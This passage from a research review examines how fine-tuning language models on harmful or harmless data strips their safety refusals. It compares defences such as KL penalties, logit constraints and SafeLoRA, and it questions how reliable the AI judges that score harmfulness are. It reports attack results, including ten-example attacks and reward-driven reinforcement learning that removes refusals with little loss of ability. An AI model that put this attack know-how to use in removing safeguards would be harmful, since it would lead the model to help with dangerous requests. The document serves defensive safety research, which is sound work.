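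The method did less well on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, ASR was 94.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 80.0 percent with the constraint on early tokens. Maths accuracy was 56.6 percent before training, 81.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.0 percent with the constraint, so the constraint removed the whole gain in maths accuracy and improved safety only a little.

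### Penalties on chosen words

Wang, Shi and colleagues kept the probabilities of 50 tokens close to those of the aligned model at every position in the answer. They chose the tokens whose average probability in refusals had risen most between a base model and its safety-trained version, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Blocking these tokens raised the attack success rate from 33.5 to 41.5 percent, while blocking 50 random tokens raised it only to 34.0 percent.

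They then built up a KL penalty in stages, using news classification data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 95.0 percent on HarmBench.

| Penalty | Task accuracy (%) | HarmBench ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| KL on the 50 safety tokens | 88.5 | 69.0 |
| Larger weights on the most important tokens | 89.2 | 51.5 |
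| Adding a reference that does not see the prompt | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| Fading out that reference later in the answer | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped only a little. Wang, Shi and colleagues got the biggest improvement by changing the reference, which is the centre of the prior. They mixed in predictions that the aligned model makes without the prompt. At each position of a harmful training answer, the aligned model normally predicts the next token from the harmful request and the part of the answer already written. It may then continue the answer instead of refusing, so a prior centred on it is safe only in contexts where it still behaves safely.

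The first row also bears on the scale of the penalty that Kaczér and colleagues used. Wang, Shi and colleagues average the divergence over token positions and used a weight of 3 in their main experiments. Their whole-vocabulary version left most of the damage in place and let the model learn the task. If it also used a weight of 3, its penalty was nominally 30 times stronger than that of Kaczér and colleagues. The data and training settings differ, but the result is consistent with Kaczér and colleagues summing the divergence over tokens rather than averaging it.

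Bach and Tran (2026) used a simpler penalty in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, the squared change in the logits of a few refusal words such as "I" and "cannot", which amounts to a Gaussian prior on those logits. On Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca with LoRA, constraining the logit of "I" cut harmful responses from 23.7 to 2.9 percent at rank 16, and from 31.7 percent to zero at rank 32. In a separate comparison, plain LoRA had an attack success rate of 16.7 percent and a loss of 0.79 on held-out task data. A penalty of 1 cut the attack success rate to 2.9 percent and a penalty of 2 cut it to 0.58 percent, while the loss rose only to 0.80 and 0.81.

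The benefit probably does not come from protecting refusal words in particular, since constraining randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. Bach and Tran say that they do not know why. Raw logits are an imperfect measure of behaviour because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A model could keep the logit of "I" fixed, raise all the others and refuse less often with no penalty. More plausibly, holding a few logits fixed at every position restrains the whole model, because each logit depends on the network's final internal state. Much of the benefit would then come from a general pull toward θ_A, as with the penalty that Yang and colleagues tested.

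### Weights and activations together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* combines a constraint on weights with one on activations. For the weights, the researchers ran harmful prompts through the aligned model and recorded the inputs X to one weight matrix W in each constrained layer. They then removed from every update ΔW the part that would noticeably change the output on those inputs, so that ΔW X ≈ 0. The squared change in the layer's output is

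‖ΔW X‖² = Tr(ΔW XXᵀ ΔWᵀ),

so the constraint is like a Gaussian prior with precision proportional to XXᵀ, made infinitely strong where XXᵀ is large and removed elsewhere. It resembles a Fisher-weighted prior, but it ignores how much each layer's output affects the final answer.

To constrain the activations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. They chose the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and penalised changes in them on harmful prompts. Both constraints therefore use safety prompts, as the theory recommends. Across three tasks, the two constraints together cut Llama-2-7B's average share of harmful answers from 52.5 to 10.8 percent and left task accuracy at 85 percent.

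The researchers argue that each constraint is insufficient alone, partly because activations can shift even when the weights hardly change. For a fixed prompt, the weights determine the activations, so that argument fails if it is applied to the whole network. It does apply when only one matrix per layer is constrained, because the other matrices can still change. Those changes alter the inputs to the constrained matrix, so an X measured before training becomes out of date.

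Their own comparison gives mixed support for combining the weight and activation constraints. On Mistral-7B, 19.3 percent of answers were harmful with the weight constraint alone, 31.9 percent with the activation constraint alone and 23.8 percent with both. Task accuracy was higher with both constraints (86.2 percent) than with the weight constraint alone (82.2 percent). On the other three models, the combination was both safer and more accurate on average.

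## Fine-tuning attacks and how much data overwhelms safety

In published attacks, ten harmful training examples have removed most of a model's refusals, and a hundred harmless ones have sometimes removed nearly as many. Almost all of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, with no penalty during training and no averaging afterwards, so they measure how long safety lasts when the starting weights are its only protection.

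### The first doses

In 2023, Qi and colleagues set the pattern for later work with experiments on two models that are now old, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then sent it their 330 test requests in 11 categories. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst score.

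| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Five weight updates raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 50 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents. With 100 examples, the number of passes over the data made little difference to the harmfulness rate.

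Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety less, but still substantially. One pass over the Alpaca instruction dataset raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama 2. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently, perhaps because the original safety data covered these categories less well.

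*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists two other early attacks. Xianjun Yang and colleagues removed safeguards with 100 harmful examples while preserving the models' other abilities, and Qiusi Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340.

### Doses on newer models

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, in five passes. They started from the released Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and from versions they had further trained on 256 or 10,000 safety examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on the requests that Qi and colleagues collected, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

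| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
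| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning did nearly all its damage to safety within the first 100 examples. By 5,000 examples, it had also damaged the model's general abilities. The released Llama's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether much larger models are this fragile.

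*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) tested fine-tuning on a mix of harmful and harmless user examples, with the harmful share held fixed. The model gave harmful answers to 16.2 percent of test requests after 1,000 user examples, 38.7 percent after 1,500, 55.7 percent after 2,000 and 63.2 percent after 2,500. The researchers increased the amount of safety data along with the user data, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding user data.

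Reinforcement learning does more damage than supervised fine-tuning on the same requests. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 4,000 harmful requests. The model learned from prepared answers in the supervised runs, while in the reinforcement run it wrote its own answers and received a reward for harmful ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with harmfulness measured on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests.

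| Training | Learning rate | Harmful answers (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.8 | 89.4 |
| Supervised | 0.000001 | 30.0 | 87.6 |
| Supervised | 0.00001 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Supervised | 0.00005 | 68.1 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement | 0.000001 | 78.6 | 89.2 |

The reinforcement learning attack usually needed fewer than 100 updates. It removed refusals with almost no loss of ability, while the supervised runs either left most refusals in place or made the model much worse at maths. *Bait* (2026) reports that several concurrent studies reached the same conclusion.

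The Bayesian formula for reinforcement learning, p_new ∝ p_A × exp(r/β), may explain why ability survives. Among answers that earn the same reward, reinforcement learning keeps the aligned model's relative probabilities, whereas supervised training replaces them with probabilities that match the dataset's style. The prior was weak in this attack. Feng and colleagues used a KL penalty of β = 0.001, so by the formula a reward advantage of 0.014 cancels odds of a million to one against an answer. Their algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, so this figure is only a rough guide.

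### Checking the predictions

**Fading with n.** The theory predicts that a prior of fixed strength protects less as n grows. Apart from the very weak KL penalty in Feng and colleagues' reinforcement runs, these attacks included no explicit prior, but stopping training early acts like one, with strength τ ≈ n/(ηt) after t steps at learning rate η. For a fixed number of passes, t grows in proportion to n, so n cancels:

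τ ≈ batch size / (η × number of passes)

A higher learning rate or a smaller batch should therefore weaken the protection. Qi and colleagues found that both changes increased the damage to safety from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Feng and colleagues' supervised runs are also consistent with this, with harmfulness rising from 30.0 to 68.1 percent as the learning rate increased.

In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, protection also faded as the number of fine-tuning examples, n, grew. For the Llama model with 10,000 added safety examples, LoRA did 18 percent as much damage as full fine-tuning at n = 100 and 46 percent as much at n = 5,000. This ratio rose with n for all six starting models. The results match the formula for τ only qualitatively, because the formula assumes plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, and LoRA training meets neither condition.

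**The λ² law.** These studies did not average weights, so they don't test it.

Qi and colleagues tested amounts of openly harmful data that were too far apart to show a flip from safe to harmful behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already lost most of its safety at the smallest amount. They also trained it on ten examples that contained no openly harmful text and varied the number of passes. The harmfulness rate was 7.3 percent after three passes, 49.1 percent after five and 87.3 percent after ten. The log odds of harmfulness rose by about 1.25 nats per pass between the third and fifth passes, and by about 0.39 per pass between the fifth and tenth. Repeated passes therefore act like new evidence, but later passes have less effect.

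The mixed-data results show the same slowdown. Between successive doses, the log odds of a harmful answer rose by 1.18, 0.69 and 0.31 nats, whereas the two-hypothesis model predicts equal steps. The difference could arise if the judge would never count more than 66 percent of the answers as harmful. Measured relative to that ceiling, the steps become 1.47, 1.34 and 1.43 nats. But this is weak support for the model, because the ceiling was chosen to make the steps equal and there are only four data points.

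So harm across a test set rises gradually over some dose ranges and very steeply over others. This is compatible with each request switching suddenly from refusal to compliance at its own threshold. Testing that would require refusal margins for individual requests, which none of these studies reports.

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of overlap between H and F, although they did not measure curvature. They chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, ASR was 54.2 percent with these examples and 83.0 percent with random ones. Under another ranking method, the least conflicting set did slightly more damage than random examples to the model with 10,000 safety examples (70.6 against 63.4 percent). Overlap seems to affect how bad the damage is, but low gradient overlap does not prevent it.

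These attacks don't test the prediction that a prior fails on tasks far from the aligned model, because none of them applied a prior while varying that distance.

### Ten thousand refusals against a hundred harmless examples

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, safety training on 10,000 refusals brought the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to about 60 percent. This is hard to explain if safety training acts as a fixed prior whose strength depends only on the number of examples used to build it.

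Taken alone, this result is possible. If each of m safety examples counts once, the model keeps a fraction nh/(nh + mf) of the move, the same formula as for safety examples added during training. With n = 100 fine-tuning examples and m = 10,000 safety examples, this fraction is one half if the task curvature h is 100 times the safety curvature f. A Gaussian prior weights each safety example by how much information it carries, and a refusal that the model already gives with near certainty carries very little.

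The recovery rules out a fixed prior. Ten more safety examples brought ASR back to zero after the 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000. In the calculation above, ten more safety examples would only change the fraction kept from 50 percent to 49.98 percent. The two-hypothesis model can't explain the recovery either. If 100 harmless examples outweigh 10,000 refusals, each harmless example must provide at least 100 times as much evidence as a refusal, so ten more refusals couldn't outweigh them.

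Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, but the result of fine-tuning depends on the order. In gradient descent, an example's effect depends on how improbable it is under the current model. If a model refuses with probability 0.999, training on another refusal changes the refusal margin in proportion to 0.001. Once the probability has dropped to 0.3, the same example changes the margin 700 times as much.

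Keeping the original 10,000 refusals in the training loss would have protected the model far better than you would expect from the small curvature of their loss at θ_A. Moving the margin on all of them to −1 would add about 13,000 nats, and fitting 100 harmless answers could hardly reduce the loss by that much. Ordinary fine-tuning drops those refusals from the loss and keeps only the weights they produced.

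Qi and colleagues' results with mixed data support this reading. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8 percent, despite its extensive safety training. Adding 10 safety examples to the same run lowered the rate to 72.1 percent, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4 percent, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0 percent. A few dozen safety examples in the fine-tuning data did more to prevent harmful answers than all the earlier safety training. The effect per example fell quickly. The first 10 reduced the log odds of a harmful answer by 0.147 nats each, the next 40 by 0.049 and the last 50 by 0.004.

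Zhang and colleagues, who repaired models by training on a single refusal, found that the size of the earlier attack hardly affected the result. After training on 500 harmful examples, three models had attack success rates of at least 98.5 percent, which the repair lowered to 0, 16.4 and 10.3 percent. After 1,000 examples, the repair lowered the rates to 0, 17.0 and 10.6 percent. If evidence simply accumulated, doubling the number of harmful examples should have made the repair much harder.

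Adding more safety examples before fine-tuning does not always leave a model safer afterwards. On both model families, and on both Alpaca and Dolly, the version with 256 added safety examples was less safe than the released model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The version with 10,000 was safer than both in three of the four cases. A prior whose strength simply grows with the number of safety examples would not produce this pattern. The narrow-data effect that Huang and colleagues found may be part of the reason, if a small set of refusals teaches a narrower behaviour than the original safety training did.

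### Repairing the two-hypothesis model

The two-hypothesis model, in which a few strong pieces of evidence switch the language model from refusing to complying, fits the results for small amounts of harmful data reasonably well. But it predicts no change from data that both hypotheses explain equally well, and harmless data do cause a change.

The simplest repair is to treat harmless instruction data as weak evidence for compliance. The released Llama went from 6.2 to 75.4 percent after 100 Alpaca examples, which shifts the log odds by 3.8 nats, or 0.038 nats per example. But LoRA training on the same number of Alpaca examples moved the log odds about 1 nat the other way. Evidence should depend on the data and the hypotheses, so the choice of training method should not reverse its sign. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 for one pass over all of Alpaca, hundreds of times more data, and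 it ended at only 16.1 percent, though they used an older model, a lower learning rate and a stricter score.

A second way to repair the Bayesian account is to treat harmful examples as evidence and harmless ones as a source of damage. Harmful examples would change which assistant the model portrays, while harmless ones would disturb the weights that produce refusals, especially when training takes large steps. This explains why LoRA and gentler training settings help so much with harmless data, and why a short apology at the start of the reply can restore many refusals. The division can't be clean, because Feng and colleagues' harmful data also did much less damage at a low learning rate. Still, this account fits the results better than one based on evidence alone.

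Because of this separation, adding safety examples should work well against harmful data, where they act as competing evidence, and less well against general disturbance. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 left it at 22.1 percent, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

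### Elasticity and the pull of pre-training

A third repair is to centre the prior on the pre-trained model instead of the aligned one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, because pre-training used far more data than safety training. They call this tendency elasticity. On this view, pre-training supplies the strong prior, safety training changes it only slightly, and almost any further training can undo that change.

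Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so they measure how much of a dataset the model has forgotten by how much worse it compresses that dataset. They consider a model that learns from three datasets together: a large one for pre-training (D₁), a smaller one for safety (D₂) and a very small one for later fine-tuning (D₃). The model's probabilities are then an average of the three datasets' probabilities, weighted by size. If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, they prove that as D₃ grows, compression of the safety data worsens about k times as fast as compression of the pre-training data. They compare D₁ and D₂ to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

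The proof assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also assumes joint training, which is a more serious problem because real models learn from the datasets in sequence. Suppose pre-training text contains refusals of a certain request 10 percent of the time, the safety data contain them every time, and k = 1,000. A jointly trained model would refuse only 10.1 percent of the time. In practice, safety training often brings refusals close to 100 percent because it comes after pre-training. Fine-tuning has the same advantage over safety training because it comes later still.

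The theorem also concerns the ratio between two rates. In Ji and colleagues' formulas, the safety data lose compression at a rate that falls roughly as 1/k, while the rate for the pre-training data falls as 1/k². A larger pre-training set therefore slows both losses but increases the ratio between them. In their experiments, more pre-training made safety fall faster at first, which the theorem does not predict.

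Those experiments tested two effects. The test for "resistance" used three checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. It compared the loss from training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers with the loss from training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers. The second loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also use different target texts, so the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict.

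To test for "rebound", they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe data started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off, and they ended up less safe. The faster initial fall alone would be unsurprising, since a safer model has more safety to lose. The lower final safety is more surprising, because in any Bayesian account extra safe data should leave a model at least as safe. Rebound was stronger in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in smaller ones, and in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had seen 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. It also appeared when they reversed the order and trained on negative film reviews before positive ones.

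*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and argues that examples with large gradients cause models to return to their pre-trained behaviour. Avoiding large-gradient examples can be at most a partial defence, because even the least conflicting examples in Guo and colleagues' experiment did severe damage.

Huang and colleagues show that models keep a trace of safety training in their output probabilities even after their behaviour returns to its old level. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then reversed the training until its safety score matched the original. In one run, the log probability of the safe answers was −1.376 per token before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. A pull toward pre-training is compatible with this trace but doesn't explain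 it.

If pre-training is the stronger prior, putting safety into it should help safety survive fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* provides some support for this. It inserted short safety judgements throughout the pre-training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so that the model learned to check what it had just written. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased this behaviour when the model had learned it only in post-training, but took much longer to do so when the model had also learned it in pre-training.

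*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such benefit. Pre-training on more text about well-behaved AI made models better behaved at first, but they became as misaligned as the others after narrow harmful fine-tuning. If fine-tuned models simply reverted to their pre-training, these models should have resisted the fine-tuning better. The results may differ because the earlier study had the model practise a behaviour, while this one had it read about one. Pre-training can make some safety habits last longer, but the evidence doesn't support using the amount of pre-training data to measure the prior's strength.

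### Who controls the training

A prior protects a model only if the person running the training applies it. When a customer uploads data to a provider's fine-tuning service, the provider can add a penalty, mix in safety examples, limit the learning rate, average the weights afterwards or refuse to release the result. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip all of these.

*Beyond Safe Data* tested fine-tuning with and without two protective measures. In the hosted setting, the provider mixed about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and changed the prompt format so that each reply began with a safety judgement. With both measures, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0 percent after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, it was 20.75 and 79.5 percent. Most of the protection against harmful data therefore came from measures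 that a user with open weights can remove, even though the model had practised safety judgements throughout pre-training.

A provider's control over fine-tuning helps only if the provider uses it. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo as customers, they could choose only the data and the number of passes over it. OpenAI set everything else, but fine-tuning on ten examples still raised the harmfulness rate to 88.8 percent. They informed OpenAI before publishing, so the company may have changed its service since.

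A small safety set is far more effective when used during or after the customer's training than before it, which suggests that a provider should either keep a few dozen general refusals to add to each job or repair the model at the end. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) takes the first approach for code-generating models and reinforces refusals within the fine-tuning objective.

In reinforcement learning, the provider can set the penalty strength, β. Suppose the aligned model gives a harmful answer with odds of one in a million, and that answer can earn at most 1 more reward than the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would give the harmful answer at most about 2 percent of the time, but at β = 0.001 it could give it almost always. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a penalty of 0.1 reduced a small model's maths accuracy by only 3 points, which may be acceptable. The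 provider would also have to limit the size of the reward, because the change in odds depends only on the reward divided by β.

Developers who release a model's weights have to build any protection into them beforehand. Feng and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with very little variation. In Bayesian terms, this makes the prior probability of a harmful answer so low that reinforcement learning almost never has one to reward. They prove that the size of the training gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. They also made the model's ability degrade if an attacker pushed it away from its low-variation answers. Across three models and four reinforcement algorithms, the method reduced harmfulness scores by 52.4 percent on average, compared with 6.4 percent for earlier defences. Supervised fine-tuning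 still works despite the lack of variation because the dataset provides the harmful answers, so developers would need a separate defence against it.

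## How reliable the safety measurements are

The choice of judge can change a model's measured harmfulness by more than many defences do. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that three AI judges marked about 23, 16 and 11 percent of the same answers unsafe.

### Harm that rises and then falls

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on Alpaca and four other harmless datasets. Of those four, GSM8K (maths) and Science10k require written reasoning, ARC requires a multiple-choice letter, and BoolQ requires "true" or "false". The team tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for 400 checkpoints in total. Each checkpoint responded to 1,840 harmful requests. The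 main judge of the responses was Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. A second judge decided only whether a response complied with the request.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, while task accuracy kept improving. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. Qwen-4B, which gave harmful answers to 27 percent of the requests before fine-tuning, ended safer. Only Llama-1B ended less safe on average.

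A steadily fading prior does not predict this. Longer training acts like a weaker prior, so the damage should grow until training converges. But that prediction assumes the safety curvature F and the task curvature H have the same principal directions. Take the earlier example with a sharp and a flat direction and a step size of 0.5, and suppose safety depends on the difference between the two moves. After 10 steps, the sharp move is almost complete but the flat move has barely begun, and the safety loss is 0.45. As the flat move catches up, the loss falls to 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.003 after 500. An equal-strength prior with τ = 10 and n = 100 would do harm here, because it would hold the model at a safety loss of 0.33, although the loss at θ_T is zero.

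The learning rate may also be responsible. It peaked early in the first pass and then declined, so large, noisy steps could have done most of their damage at the start. Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that the cause of the recovery is unclear.

The drop in harmfulness between the first and fifth passes may depend on the judge. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over five passes, but they used the judge that scores compliance, different data and a learning rate one tenth as high. On Llama-1B, which both teams tested, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard's harmfulness scores often fell over the same span while compliance rose. Llama Guard can't fully explain the drop, because Qi and colleagues also found one with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after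 training on Alpaca fell from 31.8 percent after one pass to 23.0 percent after five.

### One-word answers

Models trained on ARC or BoolQ often answered safety questions with a single letter or word too. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe even though it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Llama Guard probably makes this mistake because its training data contained few replies like this. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, harmfulness scores rose with perplexity, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues used to measure incoherence.

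The theory's own measure of safety, the KL divergence from the aligned model, has a similar flaw. It grows whenever the fine-tuned model stops giving the old answers, whether it replaces a refusal with dangerous instructions or with the word "FALSE". A prior centred on θ_A therefore penalises both changes. The refusal margin handles this case better because it compares only refusing with complying.

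Kaczér and colleagues avoided the error by counting an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. This rule creates the opposite risk, because a model's misalignment score can fall when its answers become incoherent. Researchers therefore need to report both the misalignment rate and the incoherence rate.

### Refusing and doing no harm

A model can answer a harmful request without refusing or helping, for example by explaining why the plan is illegal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a refusal classifier with Llama Guard on 91,090 replies to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653, and in 92 percent of those the classifier found no refusal but Llama Guard rated the reply safe. About a tenth of all replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, and a refusal margin leaves them out.

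*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. It reports an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of replies containing no refusal keyword, and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 assigned by GPT-4. After ordinary LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 had an ASR of 95.8 percent and a harmfulness score of 4.66. After training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, the ASR was nearly as high, at 86.7 percent, but the harmfulness score was only 2.25. The harmless data therefore did almost as much damage as the harmful data when measured by ASR, but about a third as much when measured by the harmfulness score.

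Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful can depend on the requests used to test it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, after maths training, Llama-8B was much less harmful than it had originally been on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

### When judge errors cancel

A judge that makes the same errors on every model distorts absolute rates but does not affect tests of the λ² law. Suppose it flags a fraction a of safe answers and a fraction b of harmful ones. If the true harmful rate is p, the measured rate is

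a + (b − a)p

The law concerns the damage to the averaged model as a share of the damage to θ_T, with both measured relative to the aligned model. Subtracting the aligned model's rate cancels a, and dividing cancels b − a, so the measured share equals the true share.

In practice, a and b vary between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) ran 10 attacks on 25 models and scored the answers with two common judges. One judge was consistently stricter about what counts as a successful attack, but the size of the gap depended on the model and the attack. One-word answers also make a and b vary. Suppose the true harmful rates are 2 percent for the aligned model, 40 percent for θ_T and 12 percent for the average of the two models, so that 26 percent of the damage remains. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.9 for all three, the measured share is also 26 percent. If the judge instead wrongly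 flags 20 percent of θ_T's safe answers because they are garbled, the measured share falls to 21 percent, and averaging appears to remove more of the damage than it does.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters about as much as the choice of judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions shifted safety scores by up to 24 percentage points and reversed the order of some mid-ranked models. So the benchmarks leave too much unspecified, but without human labels the study can't show which wording is right.

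*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels and found that they were on average only slightly better than chance. This result is less worrying for fine-tuning studies because most of the answers came from prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The researchers also labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the clear refusals that are easiest to judge. Still, one judge's accuracy was as low as 45 percent on Llama-3.1-8B's flagged answers to plain requests. Using several judges doesn't reliably help, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

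### Comparing methods at equal task performance

A method that stops a model from learning will usually make it look safer, because a model that stays at θ_A keeps θ_A's refusals. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates. The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks but also a larger rise in ASR. A defence that slows learning as much as the lower rate does would appear to protect the model even if it did nothing specific to safety.

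Under the λ² law, interpolation that keeps a share g of the task gain has λ = 1 − √(1 − g) and leaves λ² of the damage. Another method that keeps the same share is worth using only if it leaves less damage than that. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that both scores follow the law.

| Invented example | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 40 | 2 |
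| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70 | 22 |
| Fine-tuning with a new penalty | 64 | 8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, averaged with λ = 0.55 | 64 | 8 |

The penalty seems to prevent 14 points of harm compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it prevents none compared with an average that has the same task accuracy.

Something similar has happened in research on task performance. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) retested nine variants of LoRA, many of which had seemed to be substantial improvements. With the learning rate tuned for each method, all of them, including plain LoRA, had peak scores within 1 to 2 percent of each other.

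Researchers should match methods on held-out loss rather than accuracy, which often barely changes with λ.

### SafeLoRA under this test

SafeLoRA builds its projection C from V, the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones, separately for each weight matrix. Hsu and colleagues give an exact version, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and a faster approximation,

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F,

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The approximation rescales the update as well as selecting directions. Along a direction in which V has singular value σ, it multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖_F, so it shrinks the update wherever that factor is below 1. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting more layers tended to reduce task performance more.

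Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking the update separately from the effect of choosing its directions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, which brought refusals to zero, and then applied a similar projection that shrank the update to 8 to 17 percent of its original size. The model then refused between 80 and 96 percent of harmful requests. When they shrank each update by the same amount without changing its direction, the model refused between 28 and 78 percent. Shrinkage explains much of the benefit, but the choice of directions also matters.

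The shrinking control interpolates weights with a separate λ for each matrix, so it also tests interpolation after harmful training, which Farn and colleagues did not test. Under the λ² law, at most 3 percent of the damage would remain at λ = 0.17, far less than one would infer from the missing refusals. Harmful training can push refusal margins far below zero, which would explain the result better.

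Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with plain LoRA on task accuracy and safety. For LoRA they chose the most accurate checkpoint, and for SafeLoRA they chose both the safest checkpoint and the most accurate one. The table shows the tasks with written reasoning. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model and task | Aligned | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
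|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, maths | 9.7, 9.4 | 35.8, 11.2 | 31.1, 5.7 | 32.7, 7.2 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 45.9, 5.1 | 68.5, 6.9 | 49.7, 2.5 | 67.8, 3.2 |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 57.7, 27.0 | 72.8, 8.5 | 78.1, 6.6 | 79.1, 6.9 |
| Qwen-8B, maths | 44.4, 6.8 | 76.8, 7.0 | 71.0, 5.1 | 81.6, 5.9 |
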